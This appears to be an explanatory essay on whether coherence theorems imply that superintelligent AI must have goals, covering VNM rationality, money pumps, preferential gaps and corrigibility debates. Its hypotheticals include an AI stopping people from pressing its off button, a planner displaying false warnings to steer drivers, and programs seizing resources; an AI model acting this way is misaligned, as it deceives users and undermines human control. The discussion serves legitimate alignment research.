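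The laptop is a good counterexample to the version about saving time, but a weaker one to the version about short programs, because a relative's ignorance doesn't affect which program is shortest. People would probably understand a superintelligence as little as the relatives understand the laptop, however. Shah's companion post describes how people once explained rain and wind by gods, and dropped the gods when they understood the weather. People who attribute a goal to a machine only because they have no better model should be much less sure of what it will do in extreme situations. They have much better reason to rely on the goal in a new situation if it has already predicted the machine's behaviour accurately in a series of others that were new at the time.

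One commenter under Fernandez's reply objected on practical grounds that, to find out whether a proposed AI is best modelled as a maximiser, someone has to work out its behaviour and compare it with what various maximisers would do. Anyone who had done that could probably just check whether the AI deceives people.

### What "superintelligent" means

Shah's four-step argument begins with the hypothesis that there will be superintelligent agents, and how much that assumes depends on the definition. In 2007, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal measure of the intelligence of a policy π is

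Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simpler environments count for more. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly ties an entity's intelligence to how likely its actions are to achieve what it wants.

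The idle predictor scores badly on such a measure. Suppose there are two equally weighted environments, and in each the machine must press one of two buttons. Only one button earns a point, and the machine's observations reveal which. A machine that acts on its predictions averages 1. The idle predictor also predicts the right button both times, but it presses at random and averages ½, the same as a machine that can predict nothing.

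By this definition, a system must pursue goals to count as a superintelligence, but those goals come from the environments. A high score shows that a machine is good at collecting the rewards it is given, but not what it would do if nobody supplied one.

Bostrom (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually every domain of interest. This definition doesn't mention goals. If performance means knowledge and skill at prediction, the idle predictor qualifies, so it is a counterexample to the claim that any superintelligence must care about something. Someone could reply that a machine that never acts on its knowledge doesn't perform at all. But we could display its forecasts on a screen without giving it a goal.

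Shah thinks the idle predictor is possible in principle and seems intelligent. He replies to anyone who denies that it is intelligent that they have included goals in the definition of intelligence. Under that definition, he would argue that people may not want to build superintelligent AI, because they could build other things that are as useful without the same risks. He agrees that nobody would build the idle predictor, but this follows from what people want from machines, not from the machine's intelligence.

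One of Leike's co-authors cited Yudkowsky's analogy of an agent that behaves as if it understands mathematics except that it thinks 2 + 2 = 5. Such an agent would be hard to build, and the co-author thought agents that are incoherent in more intuitive ways would be too. Shah accepted that an AI's beliefs would probably be logically coherent wherever the corresponding human beliefs are, but thought this was quite different from showing that the AI has a goal. The idle predictor could have perfectly coherent beliefs about arithmetic and everything else.

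Some examples are less artificial than the idle predictor. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex essay on Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, imagines a superintelligent version of Google Translate that handles hundreds of languages and complicated multilingual puns better than any human, but wouldn't want to take over the world or even to get better at translating. Drexler expects there could be a vast ecosystem of such services, including ones that invent things, before any superintelligent agents arrive. Similarly, Shah found it plausible that a superintelligent expert system, which answers questions in a field from stored rules and facts, would not care about anything. He thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. Another commenter was willing to say that GPT-3 cared, in a broad sense, about following its prompt.

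Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg have argued that an AI whose desires concern one domain cannot acquire desires about others, because desires can only be reinforced from within. *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence* objects that, if so, the AI could never have acquired its first desire in any domain. An AI can acquire desires by thinking about how to satisfy the ones it has, but it can also acquire them when the system is changed, as when people train an AI to play the video game StarCraft. A translation system that wants nothing has no desires to reason from, but further training could give it some.

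### Whether a general planner can lack goals

Translation may not require much planning, but the critical reviewer of Shah's post, apparently the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, argued that protecting the world from dangerous AI would require very sophisticated long-term plans, and that the ability to produce them is goal-directed behaviour almost by definition. Shah disagreed, arguing that an AI could find plans that lead to what a human wants when the human carries them out. Depending on how it found them, he said, it might pursue none of the usual instrumental subgoals. He gave Google Maps as an example.

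The reviewer dismissed the example of Google Maps because it works only within a model of the world that people gave it. A generally intelligent system builds its own model, starting from assumptions no more informed than a human's. Any sufficiently sophisticated model of the world implies that resources and survival are useful for achieving goals, so the reviewer concluded that instrumental goals follow from general intelligence.

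As stated, the inference has a gap, because the idle predictor also has a model in which resources are useful, yet it does nothing to get them. The reviewer's case is stronger for a machine that uses its model to choose plans. The reviewer thought it made little difference whether people or the AI carried out those plans. People following a plan they couldn't understand would become an extension of the AI, and if they could understand the plan, they could review it and then let the AI carry it out.

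Chess programs similarly work within a small world that people defined. A commenter noted that superhuman chess and Go programs had never tried to kill other processes on a computer to free up resources for a better game. Another described how a program like DeepMind's AlphaZero might learn to do so. Searching through possible moves takes memory, and a computer that runs out may shut down other programs to free some. The search could then go deeper and win more games, so training would reinforce searching widely early on. In this hypothetical, the program gains resources without planning to or even representing the programs it displaces, so the planning account would miss this behavior.

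It also matters whose goal a planner serves. In 2018, Shah said that an agent is not itself goal-directed if it shows goal-directed behaviour only because it looks to another agent. A commenter asked why doing what another agent likes should not count as a goal. Shah later broadly agreed and said he would no longer call such a system "not goal-directed", but he still saw an important difference between pursuing other agents' goals and pursuing one's own.

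Shah's qualification about how the planner finds its plans is important. Suppose one route planner scores each route by how long the journey would take if the driver followed it. Another scores each message it could display by how early the driver would get home after reading it. If a false traffic warning would make the driver leave work sooner, the second planner will display it. The first planner's scoring doesn't favor the warning, because it ignores how the planner's output affects the driver.

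A general planner that scored plans only by what would happen if someone followed them would likewise have no reason to mislead its users. Its plans could still be dangerous. The best plan for ending a disease might include taking control of laboratories and stopping anyone who tried to interfere. A person who followed that plan would pursue those subgoals even if the planner wanted nothing.

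## States of the world, whole histories and distant outcomes

The VNM theorem works for any set of outcomes. These can be world states, such as what the world is like at midnight regardless of how it got there, or histories, such as everything that happens between now and midnight. Shah's four-step argument goes from a superintelligent agent to a utility function without settling whether the function ranks states or histories. Much of the dispute over his post is about whether this is a gap in the argument or a detail everyone already took as understood.

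### The fruit cycle, twice

Suppose first that the agent that paid three pennies to get its own apple back has preferences only over what it finally holds. If it likes pennies at all, it followed a dominated strategy.

Now suppose the agent's preferences are over histories. The trades happen an hour apart, and the agent gets bored easily. It scores 1 for holding a cherry in the first hour, 1 for a banana in the second and 1 for an apple in the third, and loses 0.01 for each penny it pays. Making all three trades gives the agent the sequence it ranks highest and scores 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, while refusing them all scores only 1, for the apple in the third hour.

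Unlike the trivial utility function, this one wasn't copied from the agent's policy. It predicts, for example, that the agent will refuse to pay for a cherry in the third hour. A commenter under Shah's post described a similar function, which ranks the three options differently at each step. The commenter noted, and Shah agreed, that under such a function none of the standard examples of circular preferences are circular.

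In *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes discusses a restaurant customer who keeps paying a cent to exchange one pizza for another. Yudkowsky's essay treats this customer as self-defeating, but Byrnes points out that this assumes the customer cares which pizza they end up with. They might have no interest in pizza and be paying because they enjoy making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen.

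### Why neither extreme works

Any behaviour is consistent with some preferences over whole histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also takes this point from Shah.

Preferences over momentary states have the opposite defect. Suppose two people have identical marathon medals on their walls, but one of them took a train for the middle twenty miles. If only what is on the wall counts, the person who ran can't care about the difference. Shah pointed out in his 2018 post that functions over momentary states can't capture everything people care about, and he saw no reason to assume that an AI would have such a function.

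One could reply that the two states do differ, because one of these people remembers the train. A commenter on Byrnes's post made this reply by imagining a logbook in which someone records every event as it happens. An agent that cares about the past could then have preferences about what the logbook will contain far in the future, and those would be preferences about a state. Byrnes answered that the agent will tamper with the logbook if it can, and will then look like any other agent pursuing a future goal. He added that if nobody can tamper with the logbook, the agent really has preferences over histories, and the logbook is just how its designers gave it those preferences.

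Byrnes also notes that the laws of physics are reversible in time, so in principle the exact arrangement of every atom at midnight on 1 January 2050 determines everything that happened before. A ranking of such arrangements is therefore also a ranking of histories up to that date. He considers this an irrelevant technicality, because nobody could write down the ranking of arrangements that corresponds to a preference for telling the truth today.

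But the technicality matters to anyone who hopes to rescue the four-step argument by defining utility over world states, because the trivial utility function comes back if the states are detailed enough. For this reason, Shah doubted that world states would be enough unless they were very coarse and included only the features that humans care about. Somebody has to choose those features, because the axioms don't determine them, just as they didn't determine which of Maurice's holidays were the same.

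### Leaving out the agent's actions

Another commenter under Shah's post proposed a cleaner restriction: utility can depend only on the state of an environment that contains no record of the agent's actions. This rules out the trivial utility function, which depends on which action the agent took. If the twitching robot's motors leave no trace on the environment, all eight sequences of three moves lead to the same state and must get the same utility. The commenter knew that real environments contain traces of actions and that a real agent is part of its environment, but considered this irrelevant.

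Shah didn't dispute the mathematics, but he asked why anyone should assume that the AI has preferences over world states. He said there were reasons to expect something like such preferences, for example that people want goal-directed agents. But anyone who accepts one of those reasons already expects a goal-directed agent, so Shah saw no further use for the construction.

The commenter who had described the time-dependent function suggested letting utility depend on time, but only linearly. On the simplest reading, each fruit then has a fixed value per hour, so someone who would rather have a cherry than an apple for one hour would also rather have it for ten. This rules out the fruit cycle, which would require cherries to be worth more per hour than apples, bananas more than cherries, and apples more than bananas.

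Such functions cannot represent a liking for variety, though the commenter thought they would capture everything people care about. Suppose someone would rather have soup one day and salad the next than have either on both days. If s and l are the daily values of soup and salad, this preference requires s + l > 2s and s + l > 2l. These simplify to l > s and s > l, which cannot both be true.

A weaker restriction may be enough. One commenter argued that coherence arguments still work if the agent cares about several future moments, or about a total over a long period, rather than a single moment. They fail only when the agent's preferences about its immediate actions outweigh its preferences about their consequences. Another commenter replied that people have such preferences. Many would rather not lie even if they are confident that a lie would help them and that nobody would find out.

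### Money and energy

Some writers judge an agent's coherence by how it uses resources, as in the example of the bacterium that spends ten units of energy when five would be enough. Shah accepts that coherence theorems have content here if the agent has no preference about how it spends the resource and wants other things the resource can help it get. A robot built to test batteries by driving in circles does have such a preference, and it uses ten units because its purpose is to use energy.

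John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks most coherence theorems get their content from the choice of measure. An agent is Pareto-optimal with respect to some objectives if it couldn't do better on one without doing worse on another. He wrote that any system is Pareto-optimal with respect to objectives invented to fit it, but that not every system is when the objectives are money, energy or other resources people care about.

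He also objected to relying on resources, because a powerful agent might produce enormous quantities of them and use them inefficiently. A machine with a thousand power stations could waste half the electricity and still achieve far more than an efficient machine with one. So even if a superintelligence needs resources, it won't necessarily use them efficiently.

### A game about the last number

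Wentworth himself prefers to measure what happens far from the agent's decision, usually far in the future. He explains the idea in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). A cache stores a program's results so that the program doesn't have to work them out again. Suppose a program stores the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and three neighbouring entries read 3, 5 and 11. The third should be 8, so these entries are enough to show that the cache is corrupt. Wentworth calls a cache coherent if every small part passes this kind of check.

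He then applies the idea to a game. A player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns. On each turn the player picks one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise do nothing;
- add 2;
- subtract 1;
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise triple it and add 1.

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing. The points earned depend only on the final number.

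An efficient player works backwards. The value of a number at a given turn is the best final score the player can still reach from it. If each final number is worth itself in points, then 97 with one turn left has a value of 99, because the player can add 2. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70. So the value of 23 after five turns must satisfy

V(23, 5) = max{V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)}.

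This is a Bellman equation, and it holds whatever the final numbers are worth. Suppose the cache gives 23 a value of 40 after five turns, and gives the four numbers the player can reach next values of 30, 35, 20 and 10. We can tell that the cache contains a mistake without knowing the player's goal, because 40 is higher than any value the player can reach next. Wentworth concludes that the coherence conditions depend on the environment and not on the agent's particular goal.

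He thinks people pick up incoherent values much as a cache gets corrupted. For example, someone hears that spreading the word about X is very important and starts to value doing it, although it doesn't help them get anything else they want.

Wentworth slightly overstates the case in saying that a system acting on values that break these equations doesn't maximise any utility function over end states. If someone adds 5 to every value after turn six, the equations linking turns five and six fail, but the player makes the same choices because it only compares values within the same turn. It is safer to look at the choices themselves, as Wentworth does next.

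His example is another cycle. A system with a cookie at time 1 chooses to have a carrot at time 2, one with a carrot chooses a pizza, and one with a pizza chooses a cookie. In each case it could have kept what it had. If the system would choose at random between equally good options, then at time 2 a carrot must be worth more than a cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza, which is impossible. If it can break ties in any way, it could still have a goal, but the three foods must be worth the same under that goal.

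### A machine that keeps its fruit

Wentworth and David Lorell turned this into a theorem later in 2024, in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. At each step, an agent picks an action, which can depend on the time and its current state. The current state and the action fully determine the next state. Only the state at a final time T has utility.

A small case shows how the proof works. A machine holds an apple, a banana or a cherry. Each hour for two hours it may keep its fruit or swap it, free of charge, for either of the others, and only the fruit it holds at the end matters. Suppose the machine always keeps what it has. Starting with an apple, it could have finished with a banana or a cherry but finishes with the apple, so if it is maximising u, then

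u(apple) ≥ u(banana) and u(apple) ≥ u(cherry).

The same reasoning for the other two starting points gives u(banana) ≥ u(apple), u(cherry) ≥ u(apple) and so on. All three fruits must therefore have the same utility for the machine's policy to be optimal, and in that case every policy is optimal.

In general, if a policy heads for final state X in one situation where it could have reached Y, and for Y in another where it could have reached X, then X and Y must have equal utility. If Y and Z must also have equal utility, then so must X and Z. Wentworth and Lorell prove that a uniform utility function is the only kind that fits a policy exactly when such equalities connect all the final states.

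If the equalities don't connect all the options, a function that gives them different values can also fit. Suppose the example also includes plums, and the machine keeps an apple, banana or cherry but swaps a plum for an apple at the first opportunity. The equalities then connect only the apple, banana and cherry. A function that gives 1 to each of those and 0 to a plum fits the machine, so its behaviour is consistent with a goal of avoiding plums.

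Nobody in this example is trying to exploit the machine. Wentworth and Lorell see that as an advantage, because critics often object that in real life nobody will try to money-pump them, and that they would notice and change their behaviour if someone did. But the machine that keeps its fruit never pays a penny, and if it doesn't care which fruit it has, it has made no mistake by its own preferences. The theorem shows that the machine isn't steering towards any particular fruit, but gives it no reason to start doing so.

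A reviewer of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assumes only that agents try not to defeat their own purposes. The reviewer adds that which actions would be self-defeating depends on what the agent's goals are about and on its environment.

### What "far away" has to mean

The theorem depends on the rule that the machine gets no points before the end. Suppose it instead gets 1 point for each hour in which it keeps its fruit, and half a point for finishing with a cherry. If it starts with an apple, it scores 2 by keeping it and 1.5 by swapping it for a cherry in the second hour. Always keeping its fruit is now the best policy, even though the utility function isn't uniform.

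Wentworth gave the general version in a comment under his first post. Write the agent's total utility as

u_L(x_T) + Σ u_S(t, x_t, a_t),

where u_L scores the final state x_T and u_S scores the state and action at each time t. For any table of values at all, one can start at the last step and work backwards to find a u_S that produces it. So if someone is free to choose the short-term scores, they can make any policy optimal, and coherence excludes nothing. With Lorell, Wentworth concludes that if an incoherent system is a utility maximiser of any kind, relatively short-range objectives must dominate what it does.

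They compare this to electric fields. A physicist can produce any field by placing charges in the right spots, but many fields are impossible in a region with no charges. In their analogy, the charges are the things an agent values directly, and coherence restricts what the agent does elsewhere.

In the fruit example, the proof would work just as well with one hour as with two. The proof depends on several different routes leading to the same final state, and on that state getting the same score whichever route the agent took. A longer gap between decision and result usually means more such routes, which is probably why distance seems important.

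A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* pointed out an environment where this condition fails. If an agent can never return to an earlier state, and there is only one path to each state, every policy is coherent. The fruit machine's environment becomes like this if each state includes a full record of the fruit held so far. With three choices at each of three times, there are 27 possible final records. If the three records in which the fruit never changed are worth 1 and the other 24 are worth 0, keeping the fruit is optimal again. The record plays the same role as the logbook, so even Wentworth's approach rules out policies only after somebody decides to ignore the record.

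Wentworth and Lorell call their theorem a toy mainly because it leaves out uncertainty. They write that the proof fails completely if the agent doesn't know what state it is in, because a value function over the earlier states no longer makes sense. Uncertainty also creates new possibilities, such as using the state to store information for later. But they expect the theorem to survive small mistakes. If every choice the machine makes is within 0.1 of the best available, the utilities of any two fruits it would keep can differ by at most 0.1.

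| Outcomes | What this assumes about the agent's objective | Behaviour it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Whole histories | Nothing | None |
| Environment states with no log of actions | Actions matter only through their effects | Preferring one traceless movement to another |
| Resources | The agent has other uses for the resource and doesn't mind how it spends it | Using ten units where five would do |
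| The state at a distant time | Nothing along the way is worth anything in itself | Always keeping whatever fruit it has |

An agent that is indifferent between all the outcomes escapes each of these restrictions, so each also assumes that the agent cares about something.

### Preferences about the future and other preferences

Byrnes sorts preferences by what an agent looks at when it chooses between two courses of action. An agent with preferences about future states looks at how the world will be after it has finished acting, especially long after. An agent with other preferences may look at anything, including what happens while it is acting. One commenter objected that a waiter running around while the customer laughs is also a future state. That scene does come after the decision, but by future states Byrnes means those after the whole course of action, when the waiter has sat down.

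Byrnes treats preferences as part of the mechanism an agent uses to choose between plans. He doesn't infer them from behaviour, so the trivial utility function doesn't undermine his distinction. The distinction is also a matter of degree. An agent that cares only how the world will be in ten years would almost certainly try to gain power, and an observer could guess that it had some long-term goal without knowing which. An agent that cares about the next five seconds, and then gets a new set of preferences, would look much less like it had a long-term goal, and one that cares only about what it is doing right now wouldn't look like it had one at all.

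Byrnes drew the distinction because of a problem in designing corrigible AI, meaning AI that lets people switch it off or change its goals without resistance. A corrigible AI doesn't disable its off-switch, and it repairs the switch if it breaks, but it also doesn't press the switch or talk people into pressing it. Researchers had looked for a utility function over future states that would produce this behaviour, and Byrnes doubts that a usable one exists. He gives the example of an AI that aims for "Humans will eventually wind up in control". Because this aim concerns only the end, the AI could achieve it by taking power away from people now and returning it much later. The aim "Humans will remain in control" rules out that plan, but no ranking of the states after the plan is over can express the difference between the two aims.

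The corrigible AI that Byrnes sketches therefore scores each plan on how many paperclips there will be and on whether humans remain in control throughout. A critic replied that the AI's idea of human control will have bugs, and that any bug will lead the AI to turn the universe into paperclips. Byrnes agreed that this was a very important potential problem and didn't claim to have solved it.

Another commenter thought that even histories leave out what being able to turn a machine off means, which is that it would turn off if someone wanted it to. A history records only what happened. Suppose an AI most prefers histories in which nobody presses the off button, then those in which somebody presses it and the AI turns off, and least prefers those in which somebody presses it and the AI stays on. It has no reason to resist once someone has pressed the button, but it has a reason to stop people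 from pressing it. Byrnes replied that each history could be scored on whether the AI was being corrigible, so that manipulating people would also lower the score. Such a ranking may well exist, since any behaviour fits some ranking of histories, but specifying it is difficult.

Byrnes still thinks there are very good reasons to expect powerful future AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, and he criticises people who think nobody needs to build one that does. He argues only that such systems could have other preferences too. People have both kinds and were still able to invent rocket engines.

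### Whether the choice of outcomes is an assumption

Wentworth and Lorell think that people who claim every system maximises some utility function usually don't understand what coherence is about. In their view, the question is whether a system maximises utility over "some specific stuff", not whether it does so over anything at all. They exempt Shah in a footnote, because he had said he knew the claim was misleading in isolation and had used it to make another point.

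A commenter pressed the same view on Shah directly. Coherence arguments are sometimes enough, the commenter said, depending on what the agent is coherent over. Anyone who makes such an argument has already specified that, so pointing it out adds no new assumption. Shah suspected that they were only disagreeing about the word "assumption". He laid out the argument as he would complete it:

? ⟹ VNM-rational over states ⟹ convergent instrumental subgoals.

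Someone who starts from the middle step of the argument needs no further assumptions to reach its conclusion. But Shah is looking for arguments that conclude that people have a real chance of building an AI that causes a catastrophe, and such an argument has to start from an earlier step. Whatever replaces the question mark is an assumption that he doesn't think is obviously true.

The commenter who proposed linear utilities thought Yudkowsky's essay was clearly about world states, and the essay's examples of pizza and fruit support this. But when Byrnes suggested that work on off-switches had considered only preferences about future states, a commenter listed three papers as counterexamples. One defined rewards on histories, another defined utility on a full sequence of action, observation and action, and the third gave a reward at every step. Researchers in the same small field used both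 kinds of outcome, so a reader couldn't be expected to know which one a general claim about rational agents referred to.

Wentworth concedes most of the points Shah's argument depends on. In his answer to the reader's question, he wrote that none of the classic coherence theorems shows that a powerful agent must maximise expected utility in a nontrivial sense, because they assume properties that powerful agents don't obviously need. A better theorem would first require a good mathematical definition of a powerful agent. The best approach he knows defines power as optimisation, meaning pushing the world into a relatively small number of states. He argues that this is equivalent to maximising expected utility, and hopes to extend it to distant parts of the world.

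Such a theorem would be worth having, but if a machine counts as powerful only when it pushes distant parts of the world into a few states, then powerful machines steer the future by definition. The idle predictor would not count as powerful, however much knowledge it had. A commenter under Shah's post similarly objected that if coherence is redefined as effectiveness at bringing about future outcomes, then deriving goal-directedness from it is "partly trivial and circular".

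Wentworth is right that a coherence argument implies nothing definite until someone specifies the outcomes, and that it can imply a good deal once they do. Shah's objection to the four-step argument succeeds for the same reason. The argument's first step mentions only intelligence, and an intelligent agent could care about the distant future, about keeping its promises, or about neither. Another commenter accordingly split the argument into two claims. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason the arguer has to supply, such as how people train it. The second is that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will pursue the convergent instrumental subgoals.

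## Whether avoiding sure losses forces complete preferences

Even if we specify which outcomes an agent's preferences rank, which rules out the trivial utility function, the argument from superintelligence to goals still needs its second step, the claim that an agent that avoids sure losses must satisfy the VNM axioms. AI safety writers often present this claim as a mathematical fact, citing theorems that they say show that any agent without an expected-utility representation is liable to pursue dominated strategies. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT), examines those theorems and concludes that none of them shows this.

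Dominated strategies don't appear in the VNM theorem or in the similar theorems of Savage and Bolker-Jeffrey. The main difference between Savage's theorem and VNM is that Savage's derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences, while VNM takes them as given.

Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they concern beliefs. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it won't might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. They have then paid $1.20 for a guaranteed $1, a sure loss of 20 cents. This is a reason to have probabilities that add up to 1, but it doesn't limit what the person may want. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs, and shows that degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities.

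Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who claimed to derive the VNM theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. Thornley says Omohundro overlooked completeness and so assumed that an agent without cyclic preferences must be able to rank everything.

### The Complete Class Theorem

The best candidate is the Complete Class Theorem. Joe Carlsmith discusses it in *On expected utility, part 4*, mainly as a defence of subjective probability, though he notes that it also supports expected-utility maximisation more broadly. The simplest version assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds and finitely many policies, and that the agent may also choose between policies at random. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility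 for some assignment of probabilities, all greater than zero, to the possible worlds.

Permission to choose at random is essential, as a commenter on one of Wentworth's explanations showed with a bet. The agent can stake $1 on either side of a coin toss. A winning bet returns $3, and the agent's utility is its gain in dollars.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | +2 | −1 |
| Bet on tails | −1 | +2 |
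| Pass | 0 | 0 |

Neither bet dominates passing, because each loses a dollar if the coin lands the wrong way. But passing doesn't maximise expected utility for any probability of heads. If heads has probability p, a bet on heads is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, and a bet on tails is worth 2 − 3p. These two values add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more, while passing is worth 0.

The theorem survives if the agent can toss a fair coin of its own to decide which bet to make. It then expects ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = ½ whichever way the first coin lands, so this mixture dominates passing. More generally, the set of achievable payoffs has to be convex, meaning that any average of two achievable payoffs is also achievable. (It is enough if something achievable is at least as good as the average.)

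The probabilities then follow from geometry. If x is the payoff on heads and y the payoff on tails, the undominated mixtures lie on the line x + y = 1, which runs from (2, −1) to (−1, 2). The equation weights the two payoffs equally, so the matching probabilities are ½ and ½. Wentworth, who had sketched the geometric argument, agreed that it needed mixing. He thought this was less circular than it looks, because the agent's probabilities for its own coin are separate from the probabilities about the world that the theorem derives. Still, the proof assumes some expected-utility reasoning, because the agent has to value an even chance of +2 and −1 at ½.

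The theorem also assumes completeness, because every entry in the table is a number and numbers can always be compared. Thornley points out that without complete preferences there is no single number for each result, so there are no payoffs to plot and no line from which to read the probabilities. The theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive, but completeness and transitivity are two of the four axioms the argument is trying to establish.

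### Preferential gaps

Thornley argues that an agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, and that slightly improving one option distinguishes the two cases. This is a reply to the view that completeness needs no argument, because an agent offered two options has to do something, and if it doesn't reliably pick either one, it is presumably indifferent.

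Suppose a person has no preference between two pots that each contain $10. Adding a dollar to the first pot would make them prefer it, so they are indifferent between the two. Now suppose they have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. Adding a dollar to the egg may still leave them with no preference. In that case they have a preferential gap, which means that they find neither option at least as good as the other. A person with either attitude could choose by tossing a coin.

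An agent's preferences can have gaps and still be orderly. Nau showed in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) that a set of expected-utility functions can represent preferences that satisfy a standard set of axioms without completeness. Roughly, the agent prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose one function gives the egg 10 and the album 5, another gives the egg 5 and the album 10, and both give a dollar 0.1. One function ranks the egg above the album and the other ranks it below, with or without the dollar, but both rank the egg with a dollar above the egg alone.

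One commenter on Thornley's post found it hard to imagine an advanced AI that would toss a coin between the egg and the album, and also between the egg with a dollar and the album, yet always choose the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. The commenter expected a capable system to spend some effort working out whether the egg or the album was worth more. Another commenter suggested how gaps in preferences could arise. A complete ranking might take too much computation, an AI might copy the gaps in human preferences, or developers might train it to fall back on a default action in unfamiliar situations. These comments don't settle how common gaps will be, but the argument from sure losses is supposed to show that a capable agent would get rid of them however they arose.

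### A money pump with two decisions

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for completeness in 1997, and Gustafsson later discussed it in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A− the egg alone and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, and has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two.

1. The agent can take A, or turn it down and go on to a second decision.
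2. At the second decision, it can take B or A−.

The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it might turn A down. It also doesn't prefer B to A−, so it might then take A−. It would end up with the egg alone when it could have had the egg and a dollar, even though it knew about both decisions from the start.

Unlike the fruit cycle, this pump relies on preferences that allow the loss but don't require it. The agent can avoid the loss by taking B at the second decision, which its preferences also allow. Thornley generalises this into a policy of never choosing an option that the agent considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that turned down the egg with a dollar will not accept the egg alone.

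He proves that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices and take them into account. Suppose the agent turns down A and then has to choose between B and C. B and C can't both be worse than A, because the agent would have foreseen this and taken A. The policy could make the agent act against its preferences only by ruling out B as worse than A and leaving C, when the agent prefers B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and we have already shown that B and C can't both be worse than A.

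A commenter found a case where the policy goes wrong. Suppose an agent turns down $10 for a 50% chance of $30, wins nothing, and is then offered $9. The policy forbids taking the $9 because it is worse than the $10 the agent turned down, so the agent is left with nothing. Thornley accepted the point and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved since the agent turned the option down.

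A more serious problem is that the agent may not foresee its trades. If it turns down A because it expects a better offer, and is then offered only A− or worse, it will end up worse off than if it had taken A. Thornley blames the agent's false beliefs, and notes that an agent with complete preferences could make the same mistake. This is a fair defence of the agent's preferences, but it makes the policy less useful for predicting what a real machine will do. Thornley later became less convinced that we can reasonably assume advanced AI systems will know their trades in advance.

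### Trading across the gap

Yudkowsky replied to Thornley in a comment that offered to supply the missing theorem. He used the familiar cycle of trades to argue for transitivity. For completeness, he said that whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, and the agent shouldn't object.

An indifferent agent might not object, but an agent that follows Thornley's policy will sometimes refuse a trade. For example, it will trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

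The comment's argument for transitivity is also incomplete. The pump rules out cycles, but an agent could violate transitivity without a cycle by preferring A to B and B to C while having a preferential gap between A and C. Another commenter tried to pump such an agent by first offering it A or C, then charging a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would recognise the first choice as one between A and A minus two pennies, and would take A.

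The commenter then added a one-penny charge for taking A at the start. The agent would pay it, since losing one penny is better than losing two. But if there were no later trades and A and C were both free, it would sometimes take C. So it pays a penny for A only because choosing C would give it more options. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but pointed out that the agent never ends up with something worse than another available result. The commenter thought that paying to avoid options was close enough to a dominated strategy to justify keeping transitivity.

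Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock and saying that the theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that steers the future, breaks the axioms and isn't dominated. Thornley answered that the comparison was wrong because a rock can be represented as indifferent between everything, and so as having complete preferences. He added that his agent can be as powerful as anyone likes, provided it has the preference gaps described above.

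Yudkowsky wanted to see what such an agent would do. Suppose it is offered the egg with a dollar or the album, and takes the album. In a different situation, where nobody has offered a dollar, it chooses the egg alone over the album. No utility function over these outcomes fits both choices and the agent's preference for the extra dollar. To fit the choices, it would have to rate the album at least as high as the egg with a dollar and the egg alone at least as high as the album, so the extra dollar could not make the egg more valuable. Yet the agent did not turn down an option it preferred to the one it took in either situation.

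### Whether the omission matters

Shah rejected the claim that there are no coherence theorems, and proved a small one as a counterexample. It concerns an agent that assigns a price to every switch from one world to another. If nobody can extract money from the agent by leading it through a series of switches, its preferences can't contain a certain kind of cycle. Thornley replied that this rules out only cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility.

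Shah agreed that the Complete Class Theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, but he didn't think leaving this out was much of an error. People who describe a theorem in English rarely list every assumption. His own theorem also assumes completeness without stating it, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds.

The following year, Thornley summarised Shah's position as the view that the mistake is benign, and disagreed. The argument is meant to show that advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, and Thornley is right that a theorem can't show this if it assumes two of them. Anyone who predicts that an AI's preferences will become complete needs a separate reason, and the money pump above doesn't provide a strong one.

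Shah also thought he had already made Thornley's conceptual point, that coherence arguments don't imply that an agent must have preferences. The two points are related, but Shah's is about an agent that may want nothing, while Thornley's is about one that may want many things and be unable to rank some of them. Thornley adds that agents can be dangerous even if they can't be represented as maximising expected utility.

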